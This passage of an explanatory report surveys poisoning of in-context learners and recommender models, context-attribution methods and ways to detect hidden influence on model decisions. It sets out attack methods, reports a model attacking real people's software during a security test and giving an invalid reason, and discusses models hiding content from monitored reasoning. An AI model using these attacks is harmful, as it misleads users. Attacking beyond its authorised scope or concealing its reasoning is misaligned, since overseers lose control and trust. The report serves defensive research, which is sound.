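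Anwar and colleagues also attacked eight-layer transformers built like GPT-2, an early language model, but trained only on regression problems with 40 examples. Changing one example's input but not its label usually brought the output very close to the attacker's target. Attacks that changed only labels generally needed to alter several examples. Each input consists of 20 numbers and each label of only one, so the attacker has many more numbers to change in an input. But a changed input with its old label is a mislabeled example, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of an input that never had a label.

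Two other findings bear on unlabeled attacks. Attacks designed for one large transformer often failed on another that differed only in its random starting weights, so an attacker may need access to the exact model. Training on manipulated prompts also made the models much more robust. Models trained on prompts with three altered examples could often withstand seven, with little loss of accuracy when the altered part was the input. Nobody has yet shown that the same training would protect against manipulated unlabeled inputs.

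In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested a related attack on language models. They kept the labels of the examples in a prompt but altered the texts by swapping in synonyms, changing single characters or adding a few tokens. They chose the edits that most changed the internal vectors of an openly available model. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 10%, although the attack did not use its weights. However, GPT-4 is an older model, the attack was indiscriminate, and every altered text still had a label.

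The most recent experiment isolates the effect of the label more cleanly. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) attacks current versions of TabICL and TabPFN, the two transformers for tables discussed earlier. The attack replaces one random row of the context with an exact copy of the row to be predicted, with the wrong label. Someone who records past loan decisions and also submits an application could carry out this attack.

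Across 30 data sets, one mislabeled copy reversed an average of 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's, even though the context held up to 2,400 rows. Three copies reversed 94% and 97%. In the control arm, the same copies with correct labels reversed only one prediction in the entire study, so the wrong label caused the reversals rather than the duplication. A single correctly labeled copy also corrected about 80% of the predictions that were initially wrong.

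Alparslan argues that the models draw sound inferences from forged evidence, because an exact copy of the query with an answer attached would be excellent evidence if it were genuine. Models trained in the ordinary way on the same poisoned rows made similar mistakes. One mislabeled copy reversed almost 99% of a random forest's correct predictions but under 2% of a logistic regression's. Accuracy on other rows hardly changed, so a general performance check would have missed the attack. Comparing each query with the context caught every copy but also falsely flagged about 2% of ordinary rows, and it would miss a row that was only similar to the query.

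The study did not test an unlabeled copy, but one of its measurements suggests why that test would be informative. TabPFN's final answer is a weighted vote over the labels in the context. When one forged copy reversed a prediction, it held only 31% of the vote on average. Genuine rows of the wrong class held another 45%, up from 11% before the attack, so the forged copy also changed how much other rows counted. An unlabeled copy would have no vote, but it might still change the weights of other rows in a model that can process unlabeled rows.

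### How attention masks close the channel

The standard versions of TabICL and TabPFN can't read such a row, because rows awaiting a prediction don't attend to one another. An attention mask enforces a rule like this by setting the score $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever position i must not read position j. The exponential of that score is zero, so the attention weight is also zero.

The mask also has to block indirect routes. Suppose it stops the query from attending to an unlabeled row but lets the labeled rows attend to that row. The labeled rows take in some of its content in the first layer, and the query picks up that content from them in the second. To block this influence completely, the mask must stop the query, and every row that can pass information to the query, from attending to unlabeled rows in any layer.

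| Who may read the unlabeled rows | Can they affect the query? |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Yes, directly |
| Labeled rows but not the query | Yes, from the second layer on |
| Only the unlabeled rows themselves | No |

When the mask is complete, the attacker's influence is exactly zero, however many rows they add and however much they know about the model. No filter or special training guarantees this. The guarantee covers only the network, though. If the surrounding software rescales each column using all submitted rows, an extreme value in one row can still change the others, much as in the attack on batch normalization.

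Ignoring unlabeled rows means losing whatever benefit the benign ones would have provided. That benefit was only a small gain in accuracy for the modified TabICL that Kobialka and colleagues trained to use unlabeled rows. A designer who expects adversarial rows may well decide that such a gain isn't worth the risk, but the decision is harder where unlabeled data helps more.

Most language models already have a mask that hides later positions, but it gives little protection because the model produces its answer at the end, where it has access to the whole prompt. The mask helps only in systems that make each decision at its own position in the sequence, and only if the untrusted questions come last.

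A stronger mask is often impractical. A shopping assistant, for example, has to read the sellers' pages to do its job. A developer could have the model process each page separately, so that one seller's text can't change how the model represents a competitor's, but the final comparison would still have to use both pages.

### Product pages and CVs without commands

Attacks on language models through retrieved text often rely on hidden commands. Several recent experiments instead use text that only makes claims, which is closer to the threat model here. They still don't test unlabeled inputs, because a claim such as "experts recommend this" is testimony about the answer.

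Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a single sentence in a product description is worth to a model that recommends purchases. They showed it two headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, rating and specifications. One description had an extra sentence, such as "Recommended by audio experts." The researchers then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chose it only half the time. They define the value of the sentence as the smallest premium g at which

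$$P(\text{model chooses the product with the sentence}\mid g)\le \tfrac12$$

The experiment varied which product got the sentence and which appeared first, because models tend to favor the first option. It had 113,472 trials with seven models, including GPT-4o.

When two otherwise identical products had the same price, each of six kinds of sentence got its product chosen at least 95% of the time, but the price premium these sentences could offset ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A high success rate between identical products is therefore weak evidence that the text could make a model choose something clearly worse.

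Not every such choice is a mistake, either. If two products are the same in every other way, choosing the one that "over 10,000 customers" have bought is reasonable, provided the claim is true. Stronger evidence of an error comes from a pair of sentences with the same content. One product's description said that nine out of ten buyers keep it, and the other's said that one out of ten returns it. The model paid one of the largest premiums in the study for the product with the positive wording.

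Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, resisted most of the sentences but not the strongest claims about popularity. So avoiding free text doesn't remove the weakness.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, set up choices with a correct answer. Models had to pick the best research paper, product or job applicant from a group. In the hiring task, the best applicant met all three criteria (education, experience and skills) and the others met only two. The researchers then added an unsupported claim to a weaker option, such as a recommendation from a chief executive or a large sales figure. The models, which included Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, frequently gave in to such additions, even though they could reason well enough to identify the best option. (The benchmark also has a condition that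 tells the model which option to select, which is prompt injection and a separate matter.)

The gap in quality was deliberately small because a large one would have hidden the effect. The results therefore show how claims can affect close contests. Some of the claims are also false evidence about the criteria themselves. One version of the hiring attack adds a fake MIT degree and a fake leading position at Google to the weaker applicant's CV. If that applicant lacked only experience, the CV now appears to meet all three criteria, and a careful human reader who couldn't check it would make the same choice.

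An attacker can make a claim much stronger without turning it into an instruction. The test materials in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a study of product recommendations, range from "Formulated with dermatologist input" to a supposed partnership with a Stanford laboratory and an award. Buecheler and colleagues also describe research in which crafted web pages made working search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competitors. As more sellers used such attacks, recommendation rates fell for all products. Such pages may contain commands, so this result isn't clear evidence about text without instructions.

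Most of these numbers come from artificial conditions. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), which audits the product advice of major AI providers, points out that most research on the subject sends questions written by researchers directly to the models, not through the products that consumers use. A real assistant may search several sites and find that one contradicts a claim made on another.

Defenses against commands don't help much here. A filter that removes instructions would leave "Recommended by audio experts" in place, and should, because some endorsements are true and useful. Restricting who can write to the source, one of Alparslan's recommendations for tables, isn't an option when sellers write their own pages. A shop could instead give the model only facts it has verified, such as its own sales figures, or check claims before the model reads them. Tang and colleagues call for alignment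 methods specific to recommendation tasks. For the two sentences with equal content, a developer could convert all such statistics to one standard form, which would remove that advantage without discarding information.

### An attack that uses only unlabeled inputs

No published attack on an in-context learner appears to use only unlabeled inputs. The attacks on in-context learners described above alter labeled examples, and the attacks on recommendations add claims. Some attacks on semi-supervised training and test-time adaptation do use only unlabeled inputs, but those learners change their weights or normalization. The reversed score in the two-layer example shows that an attack using only unlabeled inputs is possible in principle, but not that it would work on a trained model.

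The modified TabICL would be a good first model to test because it can read unlabeled rows and its weights come from ordinary training. An experimenter could choose a row the model predicts correctly, find a labeled row of the other class, and add a chain of unlabeled rows between the two, as Carlini did with images. The control would use the same number of unlabeled rows with each column shuffled separately. If the chain reversed many more predictions than the shuffled rows did, the model would be spreading labels along the chain. Another condition could add a single unlabeled copy of the target row, which would fill the gap in Alparslan's study.

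With language models, an attacker might not need to design anything. New random batches changed many decisions in Xie and Alanwar's tests, so one could simply try many batches of genuine, unlabeled messages and keep the one that produces the wanted error. If every item had an independent 15% chance of changing with each new batch, trying 20 batches would change

$$1-0.85^{20}\approx 96\%$$

of the items at least once. The real figure would be lower, because borderline items probably account for most of the changes and clear cases may never change. Xie and Alanwar's batches also contained the grades that the model had just written. In an attack with unlabeled inputs alone, the model would have to answer only the query.

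Such a search would also find prompts that succeed only because the model's decisions are unstable. Trivial edits changed some decisions in the same study, and anyone who tries 20 of them will find some that work. A fair experiment would therefore allow as many attempts with trivial edits as with new messages, and would retest each successful prompt in fresh runs. Only the additional success with new messages would count as an attack through the content of the messages.

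## Detecting influence by changing the context

An evaluator who suspects that some material in the context is influencing a model can change that material, repeat the query, and compare the answers. This doesn't require access to the model's weights and works even when the output never mentions the material. Choosing a replacement is the hard part, because most replacements change several things at once.

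### Four versions of one prompt

One customer wrote that the app froze and that they paid twice. The evaluator asks about this message many times with each of four prompts. The percentages in this example are invented.

| What the prompt contains besides the query | Answers of "technical fault" |
|---|---|
| Twenty messages about an app that freezes | 60% |
| Twenty other messages from the same inbox | 25% |
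| Neutral text of the same length, in the same place | 15% |
| Nothing | 10% |

Removing the messages lowers the figure by 50 points, but it also shortens the prompt and moves the query. Replacing them with neutral text keeps length and position fixed, so neither can explain the 45-point difference between the first and third rows. Replacing them with other messages from the inbox also preserves the format, style and general topic (customer complaints), so the remaining 35 points must come from the content of the twenty messages about freezing.

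That content includes both the words in the messages and how the messages group together. To separate the two, the evaluator needs a fifth prompt that keeps the words but breaks up the groups, as Kobialka and colleagues did by shuffling the columns of their tables.

Neutral text can have effects of its own, as the placeholder "N/A" did in the calibration experiments. It's safer to use several neutral texts and check that they give similar results.

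A test that varies only the amount of material has a similar problem. Geng and colleagues had models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of political books. For the two conservative books in this test, longer extracts generally changed more of the models' stated views. But longer extracts contain more argument as well as more text, and separating the two effects would require testing neutral text at each length.

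### Separating influence from noise

Sampling alone can change an answer. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol identical inputs twice, and its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 3% of the control questions. An evaluator therefore has to run every version of the prompt more than once.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives one of them with probability p without the material and q with it. Two runs without the material disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs with it disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

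$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\tfrac12\big[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2$$

This excess is zero if the material has no effect, however noisy the model is. It is positive whichever way the material shifts the model's decisions, so opposite effects don't cancel when the evaluator averages over queries.

Squaring the difference between p and q makes moderate effects hard to see. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.5, the runs disagree 46% of the time within a version and 50% across versions, so a shift of 20 points adds only four points of disagreement. For a single query, an evaluator would need about 93 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this shift at the 5% significance level. If the provider reveals the model's probabilities for a one-word answer, comparing them directly takes far fewer runs.

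### A paired test

To find out whether the material pushes answers in one direction across many queries, the evaluator can ask each query once with the material and once with the control text. McNemar's test ignores the queries whose answer stays the same. If b answers change one way and c change the other, it computes

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84.

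Suppose the material turns 4% of answers from "billing" to "technical fault" and 1% the other way. The number of queries needed for 80% power is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.05}+0.84\sqrt{0.05-0.03^2}\right)^2}{0.03^2}\approx 434$$

Here 0.05 is the total share of answers that change, and 0.03 is the difference between the shares that change in each direction. With 434 queries, the evaluator would expect about 17 changes one way and 4 the other, which gives 13²/21 ≈ 8.0.

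Sampling noise increases the number of queries the test needs. If noise adds another 3% of changes in each direction, the shares become 7% and 4%. The difference is still three points, but the evaluator now needs about 957 queries. Making several comparisons also requires more queries. With three comparisons, each tested at a significance level of 5%/3, the noise-free case needs 579.

McNemar's test detects only a net shift in answers. If the material changes 2.5% of answers in each direction, b and c are about equal and the test misses the effect. The random letters that Zhang and colleagues added to prompts often had this kind of effect. Excess disagreement between runs can reveal such effects.

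The test also assumes independent pairs. If all 434 queries share the same twenty messages, a significant result shows that those twenty messages have an effect, but it is weak evidence about other messages of the same kind. To generalize, the evaluator should draw new messages for each query or treat each set of messages as one observation.

### Why removing one item at a time can fail

Once the evaluator knows that the material has an effect, the obvious next step is to remove each item in turn and see which removal matters. Researchers call this leave-one-out attribution. It can miss an effect completely, as the example with two possible boundaries shows:

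| Unlabeled inputs near 0 | P(negative) | Loss from removing one more |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.409 |
| 0 | 0.5 | |

Removing any one of the three inputs lowers the probability only from 0.999 to 0.990, so each looks irrelevant. Removing all three lowers it to 0.5. The drops from the single removals add up to 0.027, about a twentieth of the inputs' combined effect of 0.499.

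The number line with six uncolored points behaves the same way. Removing any one point leaves the query black, because the color spreads across the gap, but removing all six turns the query white.

Yuan and colleagues measured a related failure in long documents, where the same fact often appears in a chart, a sentence and a summary. They covered the region that a benchmark lists as the source of the answer, then every place that states the fact. Among questions that the models had answered correctly and whose fact appeared more than once, 76–94% of the answers survived when only the listed region was covered, but only 20–53% survived when every copy was covered. Depending on the model, covering only the listed region missed the answer's dependence on the fact in 41–56% of cases. Covering the same area of random lines changed only 4–10% of answers. The percentages are rough because there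 were only 25–32 such questions for each of the four models.

The remedy is to remove all the copies together. Yuan and colleagues had a model search for them. Masking what it found closed 78% of the gap between masking one region and masking every known copy. Even removing every copy doesn't show which one the in-context learner read, since any of them would have been enough.

These documents state the answer, so they are not unlabeled context. An evaluator has no copies of a fact to search for in unlabeled inputs, but can still remove the inputs in groups, such as all messages on one topic.

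### Attribution by random removal

Context attribution assigns each part of a prompt a share of the responsibility for the output. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate these shares by removing many parts at once, at random:

1. Divide the context into parts, usually sentences, and keep the model's original response fixed.
2. Toss a coin for each part to decide whether it stays, and compute the probability that the model would give the same response to the shortened prompt.
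3. Convert this probability f to log-odds, ln(f/(1 − f)), which can take any value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new coin tosses, for example 32 times.
5. Fit a linear formula to the results:

$$\ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if part i stayed in the prompt and 0 if not, and the weight $w_i$ is the part's score. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many small ones to exactly zero.

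Using log-odds solves the problem in the example with two boundaries. Each unlabeled input multiplies the odds by ten, so it adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the log-odds whatever else is in the prompt. Without the penalty, the method would give all three inputs a score of 2.3. Leave-one-out would also give the right scores if the evaluator measured log-odds instead of probabilities. Log-odds don't help when the prompt contains copies of one fact, because the second copy adds nothing on any scale.

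In one of the paper's examples, 32 removals were enough to score a context's 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would need 98 removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on question answering and news summaries with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They measured how far the response's probability fell after removing the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of new random removals. With 32 removals, the method matched or beat simpler methods. Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so they are not a reliable substitute.

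When the researchers planted a prompt injection in the context, the method ranked it first more than 95% of the time. But commands tend to have one strong, concentrated effect, while the influence of unlabeled inputs may be spread thinly over many items, which the method is less suited to detect. It needs few removals because, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains, a response often depends on only a few parts of the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues supported this by counting the sentences whose removal changes the response's probability at least twofold. None of the three inputs in the example would meet that threshold. If twenty messages each push the answer slightly, LASSO may set most of their weights to zero.

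ContextCite also removes parts of the context by deleting their tokens, so its scores include any effect of the resulting changes in length and position. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention using placeholders instead.

### What additive scores miss

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, handles overlapping items by averaging. It considers every order in which the items could enter the prompt and averages what each adds when it arrives. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide a model's prediction between the tokens of a question and those of an image. For item i among N items, the value is

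$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(v(B_\pi\text{ and }i)-v(B_\pi)\Big)$$

where the sum runs over all N! orders π, $B_\pi$ is the set of items that come before i in that order, and v is the model's output, such as a probability, when only the items in parentheses are present. In the example with two boundaries, an input adds 0.409 if it comes first, 0.081 if second and 0.009 if third. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.166, and the three values add up to the full effect.

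Calculating Shapley values exactly requires testing every possible subset, about a million prompts for twenty items. KernelSHAP instead estimates them by fitting a weighted linear formula to a sample of subsets. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to shorten prompts, found that leave-one-out is less accurate but reasonable when computing power is limited.

Whether it comes from ContextCite or from Shapley's formula, a list of scores can't show how items work together. Suppose two documents together raise the log-odds of an answer by 4. They may contribute separately, repeat each other, or work only as a pair:

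| How the two documents act | Effect of removing one | Effect of adding one alone | Linear weight or Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| As copies of each other | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Only together | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The linear weight in the final column, which comes from an ordinary least-squares fit to all four combinations, is the same in all three cases. An evaluator who wants to remove the influence needs to know which case applies, because deleting one copy would achieve nothing, while deleting one half of a pair would be enough. The evaluator can tell the cases apart by measuring both the effect of removing an item and the effect of adding it alone. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark for long records of AI agents' actions, also treats adding and removing as complementary measurements.

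Yuan and colleagues found the predicted split when they ran ContextCite on their documents. When a fact had copies, the text block listed as its source received about a third of the score it would otherwise get, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. Together, all the copies scored about as much as a single source normally does.

Extending leave-one-out can make its problem with duplicate text worse. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends the method to separate answers based on the context from answers based on training. Its rule credits everything to training if no single removal lowers the response's probability. If the prompt contained two identical copies of the text that led to the answer, removing either one would leave the other in place, so the rule would wrongly credit training.

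*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) presents RISE, a method that scores each part of the context only for what the rest doesn't already supply. By design, repeated material scores low. This helps find unique evidence, but it would also benefit an attacker who spreads an influence over many similar messages.

Some methods look for interactions directly. *ProxySPEX* (2025) found that some of a classifier's training images had overlapping effects and others worked together. But the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of items. The 98 sentences in the ContextCite example form 4,753 pairs, and a chain of unlabeled inputs may involve many more than two items.

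### Cheaper attribution

Researchers have reduced the computation needed for attribution mainly by measuring a substitute for the model's real behavior. *AttriBoT* (2024) runs some of the removals on a smaller model, whose scores match the original model's less closely the smaller it is. *TokenShapley* (2025) replaces the model with a nearest-neighbor predictor, for which exact Shapley values can be computed in manageable time. Its scores are informative only if the predictor behaves like the model.

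Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, keep the original model and estimate all leave-one-out effects together. Their method gives each part of the prompt a dial that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed). It measures how the response's probability would respond to small turns of many dials in random directions, then extrapolates to one dial turned all the way. For a typical error of ε, the number of model evaluations grows in proportion to

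$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better.

The guarantee requires stability, which roughly means that the effects of turning dials together shrink quickly as more dials are involved. The evaluator must also be able to change the model's attention scores and compute gradients, which rules out most commercial models. The only test ran a model with about a billion parameters on twelve short texts, one of which contained the answer. Liaw and colleagues call their experiments "extremely minimal" and note that removing the twelve texts one by one might have been faster. Because the method estimates leave-one-out effects, it would still give a score of zero to texts that are perfect copies of each other.

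### A model of good design

Alparslan's attack study shows how to isolate one feature of a context. Its attack and control arms contained the same copies of the target row in the same positions and differed only in the labels of those copies. The copies replaced existing rows, so the context length stayed the same. Contexts with two copies kept the first replacement in the same position.

Alparslan also avoided counting related predictions as independent evidence. Each model made 16,280 predictions, but many came from the same table, so the tests compared averages over 30 tables.

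Unlabeled context has no labels to change, so the control has to change something else. It could regroup the same items, or use unlabeled items that are just as similar to the query but support the other answer.

The study's duplicate check looks for a context row identical to the query and does not examine the model. It caught every forged copy, and its false-alarm rate averaged 2%. Most tables had almost no false alarms, but one had them for 29% of queries and another for 19%.

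If one query in a thousand is under attack, a 2% false-alarm rate means only about 5% of alarms are real. The check also flagged every harmless copy in the control arm, which is correct because it detects opportunities for influence, whether or not influence occurs. Requiring the duplicates to have conflicting labels would remove the false alarms on all but one table, but the check would then miss a single forged copy with no genuine counterpart.

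For text, the equivalent check would look for messages identical to the query. An attacker could avoid it by changing a word. A check for similar messages would flag many ordinary ones, and it could still miss the messages about a freezing app, because they don't need to resemble the query closely.

### Testing whether the inputs look normal

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) presents Rejectron, an algorithm that uses unlabeled test inputs to decide which of them to answer. An attacker with full knowledge of the learner may choose these inputs freely. Rejectron first learns a rule from labeled data. It then searches for another rule that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs, and it declines to answer wherever the two disagree. It repeats the search until it finds no more such rules.

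On the number line, boundaries at 5 and at 7 both fit a black point at 0 and a white point at 10, but they assign different colors to the query at 6. If enough test inputs lie between 5 and 7, Rejectron abstains there. Other test inputs can only turn an answer into an abstention, not change it from white to black, because the learner fixed its rule before receiving them.

With high probability, the share of test inputs that Rejectron answers wrongly, plus the share of normal inputs that it refuses, is at most about

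$$\sqrt{d/n}$$

where n is the number of labeled examples and also of test inputs, and d measures the complexity of the possible rules. (The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.) For a single boundary, d is 1, so 10,000 examples give a bound of about 1%, whereas twenty give 22%. Goldwasser and colleagues tried a related algorithm on handwritten letters. After training on lower-case letters, it refused mostly capitals, or mostly repeated copies of letters that the classifier got wrong.

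In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) let the learner accept or reject a whole test set. The learner must have low error if it accepts, and it must accept with high probability when the test and training inputs come from the same distribution. One of their tests compares the moments of the test and training inputs, such as the averages of each feature and of products of features.

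This takes a lot of computation when inputs have many features. With 1,000 features, there are about 500,000 moments up to degree two and 42 billion up to degree four. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation by testing only for differences that matter for one fixed classifier.

Most of these efficient methods assume that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* why this assumption is hard to avoid. Without it, any efficient method for rejecting whole test sets could be turned into one for refusing single inputs. For flat boundaries, that would solve a learning problem that has been open for decades. They also show that this obstacle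 disappears for flat boundaries if, before seeing the test set, the learner can get the labels of inputs it chooses.

Applying this theory to prompts would require several things that language models don't provide. The evaluator would need a reference sample of normal context, a fixed correct answer for each query, and a limited family of possible rules that includes the right one. The system would also have to choose its answer before it reads the untrusted material. A developer could meet this last condition by having the model answer each message alone and using the rest of the batch only to decide whether a person should check the answer.

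A simpler test checks one feature chosen in advance. Suppose a fifth of a company's messages normally concern a freezing app. The chance that a random batch of twenty contains sixteen or more such messages is about one in 70 million. But normal-looking material can also steer a model. Xie and Alanwar's random batches, for example, changed many decisions, yet a test for unusual inputs should accept nearly all of them.

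### A protocol for evaluators

An investigator can combine these methods by running a broad test first and searching for the responsible items only if the test shows an effect.

1. Choose the queries, the answer to measure and the number of runs before looking at results. Include queries that the model finds difficult, and record the correct answers where they exist.
2. Fix the model version and settings, and save every prompt in full. Check whether the software adjusts scores across a batch, since that can look like steering.
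3. Ask each query with the material present, with other material from the same source, with neutral text of the same length, and with nothing. Draw new material for each query where possible. Add a version with trivial edits, such as renamed items, to measure general instability.
4. Run each version at least twice, in random order. With 434 queries and five versions, that makes 4,340 calls.
5. Use McNemar's test on one run per version to look for a push in one direction, and the excess disagreement between runs to look for changes in both. Correct for the number of comparisons.
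6. If there is an effect, remove the material in groups, and also add each group alone to an otherwise empty context. Use random removal to rank smaller parts, and keep the instruction and the query out of the parts to be removed.
7. Confirm the result on new queries or in fresh runs by removing the suspected group and, as a control, a random group of the same length.

A negative result applies only to the queries and material that the evaluator tried. If an attack affects one query in 10,000, a random sample of 434 queries has about a 4% chance of including an affected one. The comparison with other material from the same source will also miss any slant common to all of that source's material, although the comparison with neutral text may reveal it.

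The protocol also cannot show how the context changed the answer. If the messages about the freezing app change it, the model may have grouped them, reacted to their vocabulary or treated a remark in one of them as advice. Regrouping the same words can test the first explanation, but the evaluator has to think of each alternative and build a control for it.

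## Detecting influence from explanations, activations and text filters

Rerunning a query with a changed context takes many model calls and is impossible if only a transcript remains. Evaluators can instead read the model's written reasoning, scan the context for suspicious text, or inspect the model's activations. Each method can miss an influence that a rerun would reveal.

### What written reasoning leaves out

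If a model writes, "Most of these messages are about a freezing app, so this one probably is too," its reasoning reveals the influence of the other messages. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading such reasoning as potentially far more effective at catching misbehavior than watching only actions and final outputs.

A model's explanation may not mention what influenced its answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and others, 2023) showed this by adding text that suggested a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the models' answers shifted significantly, but their reasoning never referred to the added text. Later work on reasoning models found cases in which a model used a hint while denying it had seen one. These experiments show that context can influence a model without the model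 mentioning it. They don't show that unlabeled inputs have this effect, because a suggested answer is closer to a label than to an unlabeled input.

Models that reason at length before answering seem to be more faithful, meaning that their reasoning better reflects how they reached their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which they were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but that comparison used only one kind of hint.

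Another approach is to test whether the written reasoning affects the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on their reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. If an answer stays the same after a serious mistake is inserted, the reasoning probably didn't determine it, so the reasoning's failure to mention the context is weak evidence that the context had no influence.

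A model can also give the wrong cause for its decision in its reasoning. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people, so the belief it cited can't fully explain the attacks.

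### Searching for factors that go unmentioned

An evaluator can't recognize an omission without knowing what influenced the decision. The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues therefore does rerun queries, and uses the written reasoning only to sort the results:

1. A program sorts the task's inputs into ten groups and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 inputs, without the tested model's answers, and proposes features that might matter.
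2. For each feature, the program writes two versions of an input, one that emphasizes the feature and one that removes it. Another model rejects features whose versions differ in other ways.
3. The tested model decides on both versions, and McNemar's test shows whether the feature pushes decisions in one direction.
4. The program drops any feature that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

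Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), the search found effects of gender and race that earlier researchers had identified by hand, along with new effects, such as that of writing formality. In the hiring task, signs of better Spanish raised QwQ-32B's interview invitation rate by four percentage points, though its reasoning usually didn't cite them. The other six models cited language ability too often for it to count as unmentioned.

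The search takes a lot of computation. Testing ten features on all 2,500 loan applications would take 50,000 decisions, plus 2,500 for the original applications, although stopping early saves about a third. The search varies features of the query itself, so to apply it to unlabeled context, the first step would have to propose features of the surrounding items, including how they group together, which no single item shows.

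### Why an omission doesn't prove concealment

Some omissions from a model's reasoning are correct because there was no influence to mention. Arcuschin and colleagues compared single responses to each version, so some decisions changed by chance. Their loan example, where they added a sentence about religion, shows how much this can matter. The reported significance level implies that roughly 350 of the 2,500 decisions changed, about 220 one way and 130 the other.

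A low citation rate can exaggerate how much a model leaves out, because some of the changes counted may be noise. Suppose the 130 were noise, and noise caused as many changes in the opposite direction. The sentence would then have caused only about 90 changes. The reasoning cited religion in about 43 of the 350 cases. If all 43 were among the 90, the citation rate for real influences would be nearly half, well above the 30% cutoff. The data don't show whether this happened, since some of the 130 may have been real effects.

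An explanation can also be sound without mentioning what prompted it. For example, an article might lead a model to recall a formula and apply it correctly. The derivation justifies the answer, even though the model would not have reached the answer without the article. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning can omit a hint and still be faithful.

In other cases there may be no step to write down. The small transformers that spread labels to unlabeled inputs do so inside their attention layers, without producing any words. Large models can also do a lot of work this way. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written steps, compared with about six minutes for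 earlier models. Sorting a customer's message takes a person a few seconds, so the model can do it without writing out how the other messages affected it.

Models can also deliberately leave content out of their reasoning. When AISI told models to omit specified content, recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test measures how well models can omit content when told to, not how often they do so unprompted. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the full report on AISI's tests, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

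### Filters that look for commands

A prompt-injection filter scans outside material for hidden commands before the model reads it. Developers typically train it on texts with and without planted commands. It learns cues such as orders addressed to an AI system, requests to ignore earlier instructions, or an abrupt change from information to commands. The filter then scores each new text, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold.

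This training teaches the filter to let other influential text through. Someone labeling the examples would correctly mark an endorsement such as "Recommended by audio experts" as harmless. Unlabeled messages look even more harmless because they are ordinary messages. If an attacker picks twenty genuine complaints about a freezing app, the filter has nothing to detect because the attacker didn't write any of the text.

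More training examples would not solve this, because influence depends on the query, the labeled examples and the model as well as the text, and the filter takes only the text as input. The twenty complaints may change the answer for "The app froze and I paid twice" and have no effect on the answer for "Please send me an invoice," but a score computed from the complaints alone would be the same in both cases.

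Even a perfect detector of influence would be a poor filter, because true statements also influence decisions. Suppose a shopping assistant reads twenty product pages, and twelve affect its choice, eleven by stating true facts and one by making a false claim. The detector flags all twelve, so only 8% of its flags catch a false claim. If the system deletes every flagged page, the assistant is left with the eight pages that did not affect its choice.

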